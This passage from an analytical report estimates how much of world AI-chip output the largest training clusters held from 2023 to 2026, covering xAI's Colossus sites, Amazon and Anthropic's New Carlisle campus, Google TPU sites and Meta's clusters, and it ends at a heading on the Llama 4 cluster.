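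Several companies announced clusters between Eagle's size and that limit. Amazon's cloud business announced clusters of 20,000 H100s, and Google's offered systems of up to about 26,000. Inflection, a chatbot start-up, said it was building one with 22,000. Such announcements can describe the maximum number of chips a customer could connect, or a plan for the following year. Pilz and colleagues left Amazon's clusters out of their analysis because Amazon had not said whether the chips were on one campus.

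Nvidia had sold only about 95,000 H100s by the end of March 2023, so a cluster of 22,000 in June would have needed almost a quarter of all those available. By December it would have needed about 4%. The clusters were therefore probably still plans when the companies announced them, but at least one company could have finished one by the end of the year. This is more plausible because Meta described two clusters of 24,576 GPUs in March 2024.

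### Google's TPU sites

Google's own sites are the hardest candidates to assess. Epoch AI estimates that Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100e on 11 August 2024, which made it the largest known site until Colossus 1 overtook it three weeks later. Reaching that capacity would take about 400,000 TPU v5e chips, or 172,000 of the faster v5p. The site's trailing share was 2.7%. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity and within three months of the true date about 80% of the time.

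Papillion was probably much smaller at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's sales table shows Google buying about 123,000 H100e of TPUs between November 2022 and September 2023, and filling Papillion would have taken about two-thirds of them. By August 2024, allowing three months for installation, the total had risen to about 390,000 H100e, and Papillion held about a fifth of it. If Google's largest site had also held a fifth at the end of 2023, it would have had about 25,000 H100e. Applying the same share to 2023 is a guess, but the result is close to the cluster sizes in the H100 announcements.

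Google may also have had more TPUs than Epoch AI's table shows. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that it produced about 2 million in 2023, twice the table's figure. With twice the TPUs, the same calculation gives a site of about 50,000 H100e.

Google's public statements don't narrow this down. Google Cloud disclosed that a v5p pod has 8,960 chips, or about 4,200 H100e, but Google can join many pods, as it did in the November job. Google Cloud didn't mention having more than 100,000 Trillium (TPU v6e) chips, or about 93,000 H100e, on one network until after this period. Google had already spread single training runs across several campuses.

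### The share at the end of 2023

Chip designers sold about 846,000 H100e from October 2022 to September 2023, the last four quarters completed before 31 December 2023. They sold about 1,289,000 in calendar 2023.

| Largest cluster (H100e) | Trailing share | Calendar-year share |
|---|---|---|
| 14,400 (Eagle alone) | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 25,000 (central estimate) | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 50,000 (upper limit) | 5.9% | 3.9% |

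Adding 10–25% to the pre-2024 sales figures to account for missing companies would lower the central estimate to 2.4–2.7% on the trailing measure and 1.6–1.8% on the calendar-year measure. Uncertainty about the cluster affects the estimate much more.

Better site records could narrow the range, but few exist for 2023. Epoch AI's database goes back to 2019, but Epoch AI thinks it probably includes the true record holders only from 2024 on. Pilz and colleagues' dataset has a plausible match for only about half of the 25 largest training runs known by March 2025. Its start dates are often the dates of the first public reports, which can come weeks or months after a system began running.

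### Growth from 2019 to 2025

The study by Pilz and colleagues is more useful for the long-run trend than for identifying the largest cluster in a given month. It covers about 500 AI supercomputers, and its main trend is based on the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The peak 16-bit performance of these systems grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7.

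More chips and faster chips contributed equally to the growth in performance, each increasing about 1.6 times a year. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Colossus had about seven times as many chips, each at least seven times as fast. The performance of leading company-owned systems grew faster than that of government ones, at 2.7 times a year, or 3.2 times a year in 8-bit arithmetic over a shorter period.

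These growth rates allow a rough check of the 2023 estimate. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024. Projecting back to the end of 2023 gives 54,000 H100e if growth was 2.5 times a year, and 45,000 if it was the 3.3 times a year that Epoch AI fitted to later record holders. Both figures are probably too high, because the record moves in jumps and a new record holder tends to start above the trend. Even so, they suggest that 25,000 is more likely too low than too high.

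Microsoft's statements about early 2024 also point to larger clusters. In May 2024 it compared the system it had just deployed to a whale, the GPT-4 system to an orca, and the one that trained GPT-3 to a shark, but these comparisons can't be converted into H100e. Russinovich said more specifically that Microsoft had been adding the equivalent of five Eagles a month since November. That would be about 430,000 H100e in six months across all its sites, or 44% of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold from October 2023 to March 2024. This looks too high for a company that provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, so Russinovich's figure may include other chips or be very rough.

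The largest cluster had to grow quickly in early 2024 to keep its share. If it had stayed at 25,000 H100e, its trailing share would have fallen to 1.2% by the end of June. Holding 3% would have taken about 63,000 H100e. Microsoft's new system may have reached that size, and Papillion probably passed it by August.

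## xAI's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built two record-holding sites in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 took the record in September 2024 with 3.4% of trailing output and kept it until June 2025. Colossus 2 took it in mid-2026 and had about 5.7% in late November. The second figure is much less certain, because the 2026 sales totals are projections and because Musk's chip counts for the site run well ahead of what outsiders can confirm.

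SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Recent sources therefore name SpaceXAI or SpaceX as the owner of both sites, while older ones name xAI. Epoch AI uses the new name for every date, so its list of record holders shows SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 in 2024, before the name existed.

### Building Colossus 1

Work began on 24 April 2024 with a new road beside a former Electrolux building. xAI put its chips in this building instead of constructing a new one. The table gives chip counts and power from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and trailing shares calculated from the January 2026 sales table.

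| Date | Chips in operation | H100e | IT power | Trailing output (million H100e) | Trailing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | part of the first 100,000 | 25,000 | 35 MW | 2.97 | 0.8% |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 2.97 | 3.4% |
| 17 February 2025 | 150,000 H100 and 50,000 H200 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 5.31 | 3.8% |
| 22 July 2025 | the same, plus 30,000 GB200 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 9.03 | 3.1% |
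| 7 November 2025 | unchanged | 276,000 | 340 MW | 11.56 | 2.4% |

GB200 is Nvidia's name for B200 chips that share a board with one of its CPUs. Counts of "GB200s" at the Colossus sites are counts of B200s, so each one equals 2.53 H100e. The GB300 pairs the newer B300 with a CPU in the same way, and each B300 also equals 2.53 H100e.

xAI doubled the site between September and February, but its share rose by only 0.4 percentage points because trailing output grew by 79% over the same period. The GB200s then added 38% to the site's capacity while trailing output grew by 70%, so the share fell. By that time Colossus 1 had also lost the record to the Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana.

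Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the site to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, when satellite images showed that xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and apparently hadn't yet connected a third substation. It restored the full figure from 7 November because it expected the substation to be supplying power by then.

The date of the doubling is disputed, and it affects the share more than the site's size does. xAI's *Our gigafactory* reports that the first stage took 122 days to build and that doubling it to 200,000 GPUs took another 92. BOND, an investment firm, counts the 92 days from the site's first job on 30 August 2024 and so assumes 200,000 GPUs by 30 November. The trailing share would then be 5.1% at the end of November instead of 3.8% in February, and the calendar-year share for 2024 would double from 1.9% to 3.8%.

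The February date is better for operating capacity. It roughly matches Musk's statements, and xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs" then. A satellite image from 6 March 2025 also shows that the second substation was still not quite connected. The earlier date may describe chips xAI had installed but could not yet run all at once.

The report of those jobs is also unusually good evidence that a site was a single cluster. xAI says it linked all its H100s into one cluster, although its page gives their number as 200,000 in one place and 180,000 in another. In September, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) still called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational single cluster, excluding Google, which can train across several data centres. By then the Indiana site had more computing capacity, so the largest site may not have been the largest cluster.

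### The share of H100 and H200 sales

The first 100,000 chips, all H100s, equalled slightly more than 5% of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in the four quarters to June 2024, compared with 3.4% of all AI chips. Nvidia sold 2.05 million H100e of all types in those quarters, of which 100,000 is 4.9%. The share is slightly higher for H100s and H200s alone because they made up nearly all of that capacity, but not the whole. The rest was mainly A100s and chips for China.

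xAI could hardly have bought TPUs or Trainium chips, so the 5% shows how large a customer it was in the market open to it. The 3.4% is the cluster's share of everything the industry made, including chips that only a competitor could use, so only this figure can be compared with the share of a TPU or Trainium site.

Counting only H100s and H200s in the denominator can also create a trend. These chips made up about half of the capacity sold in 2024, or roughly 2.65 million H100e, and the 200,000 chips running at Colossus 1 in February 2025 equalled about 7.5% of that. On this narrow measure, the site's share rose by half in under six months, whereas on the broad measure it hardly moved. Much of the difference arose because the narrow measure leaves out custom chips and the first B200s, which supplied a growing part of the market. The narrow measure cannot be used from July 2025, when the site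 began to mix two generations of chip.

The share is even higher over shorter periods. If Nvidia delivered all of the first 100,000 chips in the second quarter of 2024, one quarter before they started running, those chips made up about 15% of the capacity it sold that quarter. A buyer that wants a large cluster quickly has to take a much larger share of current production than the yearly figure suggests.

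### Colossus 2, as announced and as running

xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for its second site in March 2025. Its advertised size was 550,000 GB200s and GB300s, or about 1.39 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, last updated in August 2026, tracks the chips in operation up to June, and Epoch AI gives a higher total in its release of late November. The chip count in the last row comes from dividing that total by 2.53.

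| Date | Chips in operation | H100e | IT power | Trailing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 2.4% |
| 6 April 2026 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW | 3.3% |
| 15 June 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 6.5% |
| Late November 2026 | about 580,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 5.7% |

The June share is the highest in the table, but it depends heavily on the exact date. The trailing year used for 15 June ends in March. From 1 July it includes the second quarter of 2026, which lowers the same chips' share to 5.3%. Epoch AI inferred the June date from a satellite image and a company filing, so it could easily be off by two weeks, and 5.3% is the safer figure.

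For most of its first year, Colossus 2 was much smaller than Musk's statements implied. He announced that it had reached 1 GW while it was still at an early stage. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI researchers responded with a satellite image showing about 350 MW of cooling. At a little over 2 kW per chip, that is enough for about 160,000 chips, while 550,000 would need about 1.2 GW.

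Epoch AI's forecasts were closer, though some were also too early. The first two forecasts in the next table come from its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

| Published | Forecast for Colossus 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026 | reached between early April and mid-June |
| November 2025 | 1.4 million H100e during 2026 | 1.475 million by late November |
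| June 2026 | 1.1 million H100e on 1 July 2026 | in place by about 15 June |
| August 2026 | 1.82 million H100e in early 2027 | still open |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* usually assumes that a site like this one needs 1.4 times its IT power in total, including cooling and other overheads. On that assumption, Colossus 2 used up to 0.69 GW in April and 1.32 GW in June, so it passed 1 GW two to four months later than forecast. The forecast of 1.4 million H100e almost exactly matches the advertised 550,000 chips. The site reached that capacity within the year, but in February it had only about a fifth of it.

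### What caused the delay

Outsiders can see delays in the site's cooling. In January 2026, the first large array of fans for cooling the site's water looked almost complete, and two more were under construction. Epoch AI did not judge the first array operational until the images from 6 April, when it also counted the second batch of 110,000 chips as running.

Limited electricity probably contributed as well. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* says xAI had to bring the chips into use in stages because power infrastructure lagged behind the demand for computing. Colossus 2 runs mostly on its own gas turbines and batteries. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 300 MW of grid power for Colossus 1 and none for Colossus 2.

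xAI put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. The use of dozens of temporary turbines has led to disputes over permits and pollution, as Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, reports. None of these sources shows that a permit held up a particular batch of chips, so the dispute is at most a plausible cause. A shortage of chips could also have contributed. The 220,000 chips that started between April and June equalled about 20% of the capacity Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025, which is a lot for one site to take, although Nvidia was probably selling more by the time xAI took delivery.

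The delay was also short by industry standards. Epoch AI found that large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, and the 1-year figure was xAI's plan for Colossus 2. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025, so the site actually took 13 to 16 months.

### How outsiders know the chip counts

The owner of the Colossus sites has disclosed the number and type of chips there, which is not the case at most other sites. Musk posted a breakdown for Colossus 1 on social media, and SpaceX described Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The S-1 lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW, a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and a next phase of at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 MW. The S-1 deserves more trust than Musk's post because a company can be sued for misleading investors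 in such a filing.

Satellite images help show when the chips could have started running. In September 2025 the site had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but xAI hadn't fully connected the turbines, and Epoch AI counted no chips in operation. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, which relies on SemiAnalysis, describes 200 MW as already "up and running" at about that time. The two accounts differ by only a month or so, but the discrepancy shows how easily installed equipment can be mistaken for working chips.

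The June 2026 estimate rests on weaker evidence than the first two. SpaceX had announced the extra 220,000 chips as a coming phase, and Epoch AI concluded from the site's cooling and power capacity that they were running. It calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of computing equipment and the turbines about 900 MW, both slightly less than the 946 MW in its entry. With 850 MW, the site would have had about 1.0 million H100e, and its share on 1 July would have been 4.8% instead of 5.3%.

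Cleanview's figures provide a rough check on this. Its profile of Colossus 2 lists about 1,300 MW of generating capacity and includes satellite images from May 2026. Dividing by 1.4 to allow for cooling and other overheads leaves about 930 MW for computing. Colossus 1 had 300 MW from the grid and about 198 MW of its own generation. By the same calculation, that could support about 356 MW of computing equipment, a little more than the 340 MW in Epoch AI's entry.

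The listed parts of Colossus 1 add up to 230,000 GPUs, a minor difference from the figure of over 220,000 given by Anthropic, which now rents the site. However, The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* finds only about 100,000 H100s in the filings, along with the GB200s and GB300s of Colossus 2. The filings may describe only the original cluster, since every other source from 2025 and 2026 puts Colossus 1 at 200,000 chips or more.

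### Musk's counts in autumn 2026

Sources disagree most about the current size of Colossus 2. In late September 2026, Musk said the site was running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news report. Together these make up the advertised 550,000 chips, a quarter more than Epoch AI's estimate at the time. Musk also promised three more batches of 220,000 GB300s each, the first that weekend, the second by the end of November and the third by the end of December. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) gives a total of nearly 1.44 million GPUs, which matches 1.21 million at Colossus 2 after these additions plus the 230,000 at Colossus 1.

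If the first two of these batches had started on time, Colossus 2 would have had 990,000 chips at the end of November, equal to 2.5 million H100e or 9.7% of trailing output. Epoch AI's late-November figure is much lower, at 1.475 million H100e, and only slightly above what Musk had said was already running in September.

Epoch AI's estimate is the more believable of the two, because running 990,000 chips would take about 2.1 GW of IT power and the site had about 1.25 GW. According to the title of Morales's article, SpaceXAI is building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems "fully online", so some of the chips may be in the building without enough electricity to run them. Musk's earlier claim of 1 GW is another reason for caution, although he conceded in September that bringing so much computing online quickly is extremely difficult.

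Epoch AI's figures can lag behind a site that grows this fast. On 6 November, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, the same as in August, which placed it second by power behind the Indiana site. Colossus 2 was already the largest by computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* called it the world's largest in a report summary of the same date. Later that month, Epoch AI raised its power figure by 300 MW, which put Colossus 2 first by power as well.

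SemiAnalysis expects expansions to add nearly 2 GW in just under a year (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, *Elon Is Doing It Again*, 2026). One new building in Memphis took about five months to construct. Musk has also announced two sites over the border in Southaven, Mississippi, called Gun Range and Spam. ServerNews expects them by the end of the year (*Spam и Gun Range*, 2026). They would probably count towards Colossus 2 under Epoch AI's definition of a site.

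The share also depends on how close together buildings must be to count as one site. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separately, although they are in the same metropolitan area. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their combined capacity at about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Counted as a single site, they would have held the record, with a trailing share of 4.8%.

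### The Anthropic rental

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the deal gave Anthropic more than 300 MW of capacity "within the month". Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2.

Since the rental, Colossus 1 is no longer xAI's training cluster, and it may not be a training cluster at all. Anthropic said the capacity would directly benefit Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*, which suggests that Anthropic will use it for inference, at least at first. The title of Saleem's article, *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs*, gives the mixture of chips as the reason SpaceX rented out the site. Mixed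 chips are awkward for a large training run because the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones after each step, but they can answer separate customers' queries without slowing each other down.

None of this changes the shares for 2024 and early 2025, when xAI owned the site and ran large jobs on it. But Epoch AI's record list could mislead readers, because it shows Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in September 2024.

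It is less clear how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic rents. According to SpaceX's filing, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for both rentals through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. Robonomics' *SpaceX* estimates that this covers about 95,000 chips at Colossus 2, assuming that Anthropic takes all 230,000 at Colossus 1 and pays an average of about $5 per chip per hour. The estimate depends heavily on the hourly price, since the same money would rent about 150,000 chips at Colossus 2 at $4.50 but only about 55,000 at $6. Google's separate deal with SpaceX works out at about $11.50 per chip per hour, so there is no obvious market price to use.

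Colossus 2 has other tenants. Epoch AI lists Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Saleem reports that the AI developer Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month for GB300s there from July. At $5 to $11.50 per chip per hour, that would rent between 18,000 and 41,000 chips.

If Robonomics is right about Anthropic, the two rentals took up about 290,000 to 340,000 of the site's 1.11 million H100e in July 2026. That would have left about 800,000 for SpaceXAI and Cursor, or 3.8% of trailing output, compared with 5.3% for the whole site. Less would have remained if some of Google's 110,000 chips are also at Colossus 2. The site's total capacity in 2026 therefore overstates the largest cluster any one company could train on there, although the owner could in principle take back the rented chips when the contracts end.

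## The Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models, overtook Colossus 1 in mid-2025. It had about 4% of trailing output at the end of 2025 and about 3% in November 2026. Most of its chips are Trainium2s, and at the end of 2025 it probably held about half of all the Trainium2s Amazon had received.

### What Amazon and Anthropic announced

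The campus is part of Project Rainier, a group of sites that Amazon is building for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* describes a likely second site in Canton, Mississippi, with 214,000 H100e, but calls Anthropic's use of it speculative. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports a third location in Pennsylvania.

Some public chip counts for Rainier cover only Indiana and others cover several sites, so they are easy to misread. The table lists the main counts, which come from an interview quoted in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Amazon's announcement that Rainier was in use, the fourth-quarter results in Amazon (2026), and Anthropic's announcement of a larger deal with Amazon.

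| Date | Source | Trainium2 chips | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | head of Amazon's cloud business | about 500,000 | Indiana |
| October 2025 | Amazon's announcement | nearly 500,000 | Project Rainier |
| October 2025 | Amazon's announcement | over 1 million by the end of the year | all chips running Claude |
| February 2026 | Amazon's results | over 500,000 | Project Rainier |
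| February 2026 | Amazon's results | 1.4 million | all of Amazon |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | over 1 million | all chips Anthropic uses |

The interview suggests that nearly all of the half million chips in Amazon's announcement were in Indiana, although Amazon described Rainier as spread across several data centres. SiliconANGLE (2025) places the chips in seven buildings on the campus, the same number that Epoch AI counted as operational.

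SiliconANGLE also expected the campus to pass a million chips by the end of the year, but Amazon's forecast was for all the chips running Claude, not just those at New Carlisle. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had about 714,000 chips in late December and Canton about 320,000, for a total of just over a million. If all of them had been at New Carlisle, its share would have been nearly 6% instead of 4.1%.

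The capacity in Anthropic's April announcement is also easy to mistake for New Carlisle's. Anthropic promised nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026, which is close to the site's 1,037 MW, but it was describing future capacity and didn't tie it to one campus.

It is unclear how much of Rainier works as a single cluster. Amazon joins 64 chips into a unit called an UltraServer, then connects these units within and between data centres, so the design allows very large jobs. If New Carlisle and Canton counted as one cluster, that cluster would have had 685,000 H100e in December 2025, or 5.9% of trailing output. However, Albergotti reports that most of the chips were serving users. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evenings and paused those runs during the day.

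In February 2026, Amazon called Rainier the world's largest operational AI cluster. Half a million Trainium2s equal about 335,000 H100e, less than the 370,000 that Epoch AI lists for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at that time. Amazon's claim could be true by number of chips, or by computing capacity if the cluster included buildings that opened after October.

### The site's growth and its share

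Amazon cools these buildings directly with outside air, so Epoch AI has no cooling units to count. Epoch AI generally assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates and two trailing shares, one for the listed date and one for the start of the next quarter.

| Date | Buildings | H100e | IT power | Trailing output (million H100e) | Trailing share | Share from the next quarter |
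|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 7 | 300,000 | 398 MW | 7.10 | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 23 December 2025 | 11 | 471,000 | 626 MW | 11.56 | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 23 March 2026 | 16 | 686,000 | 910 MW | 14.11 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 19 October 2026 | 18 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 25.85 | 3.2% | |

The first three dates fall about a week before the end of a quarter, so a ten-day delay would push each into the next quarter and lower its share by almost a percentage point.

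The first date is probably too early. According to Epoch AI's revised delivery timeline, Amazon had received about 750,000 Trainium2s by the end of June 2025. Epoch's site records show about that many already running at New Carlisle and Canton by then, which would leave none for anyone else or in transit. Amazon's Trainium2 business grew by 150% in the third quarter, which would make sense if many of the chips only started running then. In that case, 3.3% is the better estimate. New Carlisle would still have taken the record during the summer, because Colossus 1 never exceeded 276,000 H100e.

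The March 2026 date has the same problem. By then the campus would have had about 1.04 million chips, and the two sites together about 1.36 million. Yet on 20 April, Anthropic said only that it used over one million Trainium2s and expected significant further Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter. Some of the five buildings that Epoch AI added to its count for March may therefore have opened later, so 4.0% is a safer estimate than 4.9%.

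According to Epoch AI, Fairwater Atlanta passed New Carlisle as the largest known site in October 2025, and Meta's Prometheus site passed it in February 2026, but each time new buildings made New Carlisle the largest again. Prometheus overtook it again in May. New Carlisle was the largest known site on 31 December 2025, so its 3.3% is also the calendar-year share for 2025.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the next two buildings to open that month and briefly return the record to New Carlisle. It later moved the date to October to allow for unfinished cooling equipment and final testing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the buildings raised the campus's capacity from 686,000 to 818,000 H100e. By then, Colossus 2 had over a million. The campus had grown by 19% since March, but trailing output had grown by 83%, so the campus's share fell to 3.2%.

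The two new buildings probably contain a different chip from the first sixteen, or at least Epoch AI seems to assume so. They add about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 750 in the first sixteen. The higher figure matches Epoch AI's projection for the next fourteen buildings, which it expects to use Trainium3. However, its page for the site lists only Trainium2. If the two buildings also hold Trainium2s, the site has about 780,000 H100e and its share is 3.0%.

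Those fourteen buildings would bring the campus to 1.75 million H100e in March 2028. If world output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, that capacity would equal about 2% of trailing output.

### How much of the Trainium2 supply went to one site

The site had 471,000 H100e in December 2025, which equals about 700,000 Trainium2s at 0.67 H100e each. This is close to Epoch AI's count of 714,000. The next table compares the 714,000 figure with three estimates of all the Trainium2s delivered in 2024 and 2025.

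| Estimate of all Trainium2s | Total chips | New Carlisle's share of Trainium2s | New Carlisle's share of trailing world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table | 2.5 million | 29% | 4.1% |
| Epoch AI's model based on Rainier | 1.9 million | 38% | 4.2% |
| Amazon's disclosure | 1.4 million | 51% | 4.2% |

Using Amazon's number raises the site's share of Trainium2s from 29% to 51% but barely changes its share of world output, because Trainium2 made up only 9% of trailing output even on the higher estimate. The 51% is still uncertain, mostly because the number of chips at the site is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for New Carlisle runs from 500,000 to a million chips, or 36% to 71% of Amazon's total.

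The concentration is even greater if chips take about three months to install. Amazon had received roughly 1.1 million Trainium2s by the end of September 2025, and New Carlisle's 714,000 would be about two-thirds of them. Adding Canton would raise the share to about 95%. That seems too high, because Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that about 15% of Anthropic's Trainium capacity was older than both campuses. Either Amazon installs its own chips in much less than three months or the site estimates are somewhat high.

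No buyer of Nvidia chips has put nearly as large a share of a year's output at one site. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 were about 5% of the H100s and H200s sold in the preceding year. Nvidia has many large customers competing for the same chips, and one that wanted half of them would have to outbid all the others. Amazon, by contrast, designs Trainium2, owns the finished chips and decides where to install them.

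SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 chips and needed considerably more of them than Amazon's own services did. According to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Rainier was specific to Anthropic and that he hoped to offer other customers large clusters of Trainium3.

The chips' low cost makes it easier to put so many in one place. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so 714,000 would cost about $2.9 billion. The same computing capacity in B200s, at $37,000 each, would cost about $6.9 billion.

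In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that more than 2.1 million AI chips had "landed" in twelve months, more than half of them Trainium. The Trainium count includes Trainium3, so it can't simply be added to the 1.4 million.

### Why the ratio is partly circular

The 29% in the first row is weak evidence of concentration, because Epoch AI originally worked out the number of Trainium2s from the Rainier sites themselves. Its calculation has this form:

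Total Trainium2s = chips at the Rainier sites ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2s × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)

Epoch AI assumes that Rainier had 70–85% of Anthropic's chips and that Anthropic had 60–90% of all Trainium2s, though it calls the second range a "rough guess". New Carlisle had 69% of the chips at the two Rainier sites, so these assumptions put its share of all Trainium2s between 29% (0.69 × 0.70 × 0.60) and 53% (0.69 × 0.85 × 0.90). If both sites had 20% more chips than Epoch AI thinks, the estimated total would also rise by 20%, and New Carlisle's share would stay the same.

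Amazon's figure of 1.4 million Trainium2s largely removes this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the sites. Better evidence could therefore show the 51% to be wrong, which makes it more informative than the 29%. Amazon's figure also implies that the two Rainier sites held about 74% of all Trainium2s, near the top of the range Epoch AI had assumed.

The site's share of world output is much less circular, because even in the January table, a 20% error in the number of Trainium2s would change trailing output by less than 2%.

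### First by power, third by computing capacity

In early November 2026, New Carlisle still led Colossus 2 by IT power, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW, according to Epoch AI. By computing capacity, Epoch AI ranked it only third, behind Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene. The difference comes mainly from the chips:

| | New Carlisle, first 16 buildings | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trainium2 | B200 and B300 |
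| H100e per chip | 0.66 | 2.53 |
| IT power per chip | 0.88 kW | 2.15 kW |
| H100e per MW | 754 | 1,175 |

A Trainium2 uses about 40% as much power as one of the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 but has about a quarter of the computing capacity. If New Carlisle used the same power to run chips like those at Colossus 2, the campus would have about 1.2 million H100e and a trailing share of 4.7% instead of 3.2%.

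Measuring the share in power would therefore favour sites with less efficient chips. In December 2025, New Carlisle's chips had a combined rated power of about 357 MW. The chips in the January sales table for the trailing year total about 6,800 MW, so the site's share would be 5.3% instead of 4.1%.

New Carlisle's lead in IT power was also small. At about 10%, it was well within Epoch AI's margin of error, and it disappeared when Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 later that month. Even before that revision, Colossus 2 probably needed more electricity in total, at 1.32 GW compared with 1.24 GW for New Carlisle. The New Carlisle figure is its IT power multiplied by only 1.2, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads at Amazon's sites.

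## Meta's clusters, from 24,576 GPUs to Prometheus

Meta's largest cluster grew about thirtyfold, from 24,576 H100s in late 2023 to an estimated 770,000 H100e at its Prometheus site in November 2026, but its trailing share was about 3% on both dates. Meta may have briefly held the record around the end of 2024. Epoch AI later credited Prometheus with two records in 2026, but its current figures support neither.

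| Date | Cluster or site | H100e | Trailing output (million H100e) | Trailing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | one of two H100 clusters | 24,576 | 0.85 | 2.9% |
| March 2024 | the same | 24,576 | 1.29 | 1.9% |
| December 2024 | Llama 4 cluster, if complete | 129,000 | 3.94 | 3.3% |
| 14 October 2025 | Prometheus | 87,000 | 11.56 | 0.8% |
| 18 January 2026 | Prometheus | 419,000 | 14.11 | 3.0% |
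| 31 August 2026 | Prometheus | 536,000 | 20.94 | 2.6% |
| 30 November 2026 | Prometheus | 770,000 | 25.85 | 3.0% |

The output figure for January 2026 includes an extrapolation for the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives 4.5 million H100e for that quarter, within 2% of the extrapolation.

### The two clusters of 24,576 GPUs

Meta described the two clusters in March 2024 (Meta, 2024) and later dated them to late 2023 (Meta, 2025). That date supports the estimate that the world's largest cluster had about 25,000 H100e at the end of 2023. Meta sized each cluster to use all the power in one of its data-centre buildings, typically a few tens of megawatts.

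Meta doesn't say whether the two buildings were at the same location. If they were, they would count as one site under Epoch AI's definition, with 49,152 H100e, or 5.8% of trailing output in December 2023.

The clusters had the same number of GPUs but different networks, because Meta wanted to compare two designs before building larger ones. One used InfiniBand, a networking system that Nvidia sells for supercomputers. The other used RoCE, which lets a server read and write another server's memory directly over Ethernet, the standard used in ordinary data centres. At first, communication in the large clusters ran at 10% to 90% of the ideal speed. Meta raised this to over 90%, partly by changing how its software assigned jobs to GPUs so that less traffic crossed the upper layers of the network.

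Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, its main language model of 2024, on the RoCE cluster and smaller versions on the InfiniBand one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training used up to 16,000 GPUs at once, about two-thirds of the cluster. Those 16,000 GPUs equalled about 1.2% of trailing output in March 2024, compared with 1.9% for the whole cluster.

### The Llama 4 cluster

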